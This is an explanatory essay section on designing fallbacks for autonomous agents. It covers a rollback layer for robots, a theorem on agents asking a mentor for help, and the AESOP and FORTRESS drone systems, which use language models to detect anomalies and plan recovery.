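Undoing an action also requires noticing that it has gone wrong. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) describe a layer outside a robot's agent that can interrupt an action, roll it back or let a person take over. They tested it in 1,000 simulated trials. When conditions changed during an action, agents without the layer always carried on unsafely, while agents with it did so 22.2% of the time. Recovery succeeded 90.7% of the time. The layer's detection rate during the run was only 61.3%, and software cannot roll back some of a real robot's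 actions, such as dropping an object.

Information is most valuable when the monitor can't tell whether a safe action exists. Suppose 1 unit is free and there is a 50% chance that the logs have been copied. Deleting them without checking gives an average loss of 5, and pausing gives a loss of 5.95. If the agent checks first, it can delete with no loss when there is a copy and pause when there isn't, for an average loss of about 3.

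That assumes the check takes no time. If the disk might fill during the check, checking is still best as long as that chance is below about 2%.

### A theorem about asking for help

When a person knows of a safe action and the agent doesn't, the agent can ask. But an agent that has to ask at every step isn't much use. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies whether an agent can ask less and less often and still be almost as safe as the person it asks.

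In their model, a run has T steps. At each step, the agent observes a state x and either picks an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Let μ(x, a) be the probability that action a avoids a catastrophe in state x, and let m(x) be the mentor's action there. The chance of getting through the whole run is the product of the chances at each step. The agent's regret is how much lower its chance is than the mentor's:

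R = ∏ μ(xₜ, m(xₜ)) − ∏ μ(xₜ, aₜ).

The researchers want both the expected regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor to approach zero as runs get longer. The agent never observes μ, since a step that went well doesn't show how risky it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

To apply those answers elsewhere, it needs some link between states. The researchers assume what they call local generalization:

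|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

If the agent copies in state x what the mentor did in a similar state x′, the added risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two states.

An agent can cause a catastrophe even if it can ask for help from a mentor who never would. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a catastrophe becomes almost certain as the run gets longer if the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks toward zero.

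The proof divides the states into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and advice about one section doesn't help in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and an agent asks for advice 1,000 times in a million steps. At least 9,000 sections get no advice, so the agent has to guess there and will be wrong on about 450,000 steps. The average risk of a wrong guess is only 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

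The positive result adds a limit on how complicated the mentor's behaviour can be. Either the mentor's policy comes from a known family with finite Littlestone dimension, or the family has finite VC dimension and the states can't be too concentrated in a few places. (Both dimensions measure how freely a family can combine decisions in different states.) The agent's algorithm then has two parts:

- It keeps a weight for each candidate policy, reduces the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers, and picks a policy according to the weights. It also asks the mentor at random now and then to test the candidates.
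- Before acting on the chosen policy, it looks for the nearest state where the mentor took the same action. If that state is too far away, it asks.

The first part limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the second limits the risk of each one, because the agent acts alone only when it has a nearby precedent. If n quantities describe a state, the regret bound shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the bound on the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

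These bounds improve slowly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent may ask about 250,000 times in a million steps with two quantities, and about 720,000 times with ten. With ten quantities, halving the regret term would take a run about two million times longer. These are worst-case figures, and an agent might need far fewer questions in practice. The theorem shows that safe learning with a shrinking need for help is possible, but it doesn't give a practical limit on questions for an agent with a complicated state.

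*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions permanently affect which states come next. It illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent with no other information cannot work out which is which, and trying either one commits it permanently. Plaut and colleagues prove that, under similar assumptions, an agent with a mentor can approach the mentor's average reward while asking for help on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero.

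### What the theorem assumes

The theorem's guarantee is relative to the mentor. In the server's dead end, the person has no safe action to suggest either, so matching that person would not make the agent safe. The theorem is useful when a safe action exists and somebody knows it. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use an agent in applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

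The assumption about similar states is the most questionable. Suppose a backup needs 50 gigabytes. A person would back up with 50.1 gigabytes free but not with 49.9, though the two states look almost identical. The 2025 paper discusses a similar example, in which the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 millimetres. It argues that a better description of the state would place the two cases far apart, and that the agent doesn't need this description, only a way to measure how far a new state is from earlier ones. The difficulty then lies in measuring that distance, which is also the hard part of novelty detection. The paper acknowledges that the task is far from trivial.

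A missing fact is a worse problem, because the theorem assumes that the mentor's answer depends only on the state as the agent describes it. The two servers, for example, give the same readings although one keeps its copies on the wrong disk. If the mentor also has only the readings, they will give the same wrong answer as the agent, and the agent can satisfy the guarantee while destroying the records. If the mentor inspects the disk, they may give different answers for the same readings, and the theorem no longer applies. Asking a mentor who can inspect the disk is still clearly better in practice.

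### Reply time and time left

The theorem assumes that the mentor answers before the agent acts and that nothing changes in the meantime, but on the server, half the replies come too late. Waiting would be better than pausing only if the chance of a timely reply were above 94%, even if a person who replied in time could always fix the problem without any loss.

Suppose half of all replies arrive within ten minutes, and half of the remaining ones arrive in each further ten minutes. The agent would then need to ask about 40 minutes before the disk fills to have a 94% chance of a reply in time. Designers can therefore have the agent ask while there is still time for a slow reply, not just a typical one. They should also use reply times from bad days, because requests can surge when help is most needed, as they did for Waymo during the power cut.

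The agent can pause writes while also immediately sending its request to a person. If the pause works, the person can attach a larger disk without losing the logs, and has as long to do it as customers can tolerate the pause.

The agent would do better still by trying the pause one step earlier, with 2 units free. If the pause failed, the agent would have 1 unit left and could still delete the logs, so the expected cost would be 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 instead of 5.95. The improvement comes from keeping a second fallback in case the first one fails. With 2 units free, backing up would be the best choice if the agent could trust the model's figure for how much space a backup uses.

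### Keeping several fallbacks available

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi et al., 2024) applies this idea in AESOP, a control system for drones. A language model can often judge what an unusual scene means, but a moving drone may crash before the answer arrives. AESOP therefore combines the language model with a fast anomaly detector, and keeps the drone's options open while the language model works.

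A fast novelty detector compares a description of the scene with records of ordinary flights. When it raises an alarm, a larger language model assesses whether the anomaly is dangerous and, if so, which of several recovery regions the drone should go to, such as a car park or a field. Engineers choose these regions beforehand because the drone can stay there safely.

Meanwhile, the planner computes one route to each available region. All the routes must share their first K steps, where K is the longest the slow model can take to respond. The drone flies these shared steps while it waits, usually slowing down, so every region is still reachable when the response arrives. Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone then reaches the chosen region within a fixed time, provided that the model of its motion is accurate, at least one region is reachable at the start, and the slow model responds within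 K steps.

In 500 simulated scenarios, drones with AESOP always reached the region that the language model chose. A planner that kept a fallback route but did not allow for the model's response time succeeded 23% of the time, and one that began planning only after it detected the danger succeeded 15% of the time. These rates measure only whether the drone could carry out the model's choice, not whether the choice was right. In a separate test on text descriptions for an air taxi, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones.

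The required delay can also be long. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for a reply. When the researchers timed models over a network for their real drone, GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9. A drone flying at the simulation's typical speed of 2.5 metres per second would cover about 47 metres in 18.9 seconds. Faster models reduce the problem, but K has to cover the slowest reply, including network delays.

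FORTRESS, the landing system of Ganai and colleagues, does the slow reasoning before any alarm. During normal flight, a vision-language model looks for places that fit a general description, such as "empty, horizontal building roofs", and another model lists possible dangers, such as high temperature or people nearby. The system stores both and uses descriptions of scenes known to be safe to set a threshold for each danger. A new scene counts as dangerous if its description is closer to the danger than almost all of the safe descriptions are.

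On the drone's computer, finding landing places took about 6 seconds, and listing dangers took 4 to 16 seconds, depending on the model. After an alarm, checking a scene took 0.011 seconds and planning a route took 1.28 seconds.

In a simulated city where some roofs had people, cars or fire engines on them, FORTRESS landed safely more than 90% of the time. A planner based on AESOP sometimes flew close to a fire engine or a rooftop party, because it avoided obstacles without considering what they were. Another planner kept 4 metres away from every object and often found no route.

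The scene checks were less consistent. With about ten dangers listed, the best text model for each setting reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on safe and dangerous scenes) of 97% for boats, 90% for cars and 90% for a walking robot on a building site. But the best model for boats reached only 73% on the building site, so designers would need to test a model in the setting where they plan to use it.

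FORTRESS helps mainly when a safe action exists but nobody has listed it. When every roof had something dangerous on it, the system found no safe plan. Its worst-case score would still rank the remaining routes, but the planner rejects any route that scores above the safety limit and tries another destination. Ganai and colleagues leave limiting damage during an unavoidable failure to future work. AESOP also needs at least one reachable recovery region from the beginning. Both systems make it less likely that an agent will run out of safe options, but an agent that does still needs a rule for choosing among bad ones.

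### Does a rule for choosing only move the problem?

Unlike a list of safe actions, a rule such as minimising expected harm gives an answer in every state. But it relies on predicted consequences, and predictions are least reliable in the states that nobody analysed. Suppose the server's copies of the logs are on the disk that "delete logs" clears, and nobody knows it. An agent following the rule would predict no harm from deleting logs that had been copied, even though doing so would also erase the copies. One could object that the rule only moves the coverage problem from actions to consequences.

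Ganai and colleagues partly answer this problem by arguing that although dangerous scenes vary endlessly in their details, most involve a limited number of general kinds of danger, which designers or language models can anticipate. In their tests on drone scenes, the checks generally became more accurate and then levelled off as models listed more dangers, up to 50. The nuclear plants' procedures use the same idea, since six safety functions cover a great many accidents. Designers therefore have a better chance of listing the harms that matter than the states in which they might occur.

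But a complete list of harms doesn't show which action will cause them. "Lost logs" was already on the server's list, but the designers didn't know that deleting the originals would also delete the copies. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* describes FORTRESS as treating a fallback as safe if it isn't close to a known failure state. Here the designers knew the failure but wouldn't have recognised the state that leads to it.

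Designers can choose fallbacks that depend on few predictions and then test those predictions. Pausing writes prevents corruption whether the database, a second program or an unidentified fault is filling the disk, as long as the command stops all writes. Engineers can test that one command hundreds of times, including on nearly full disks, even though they can't test the server in states they haven't thought of.
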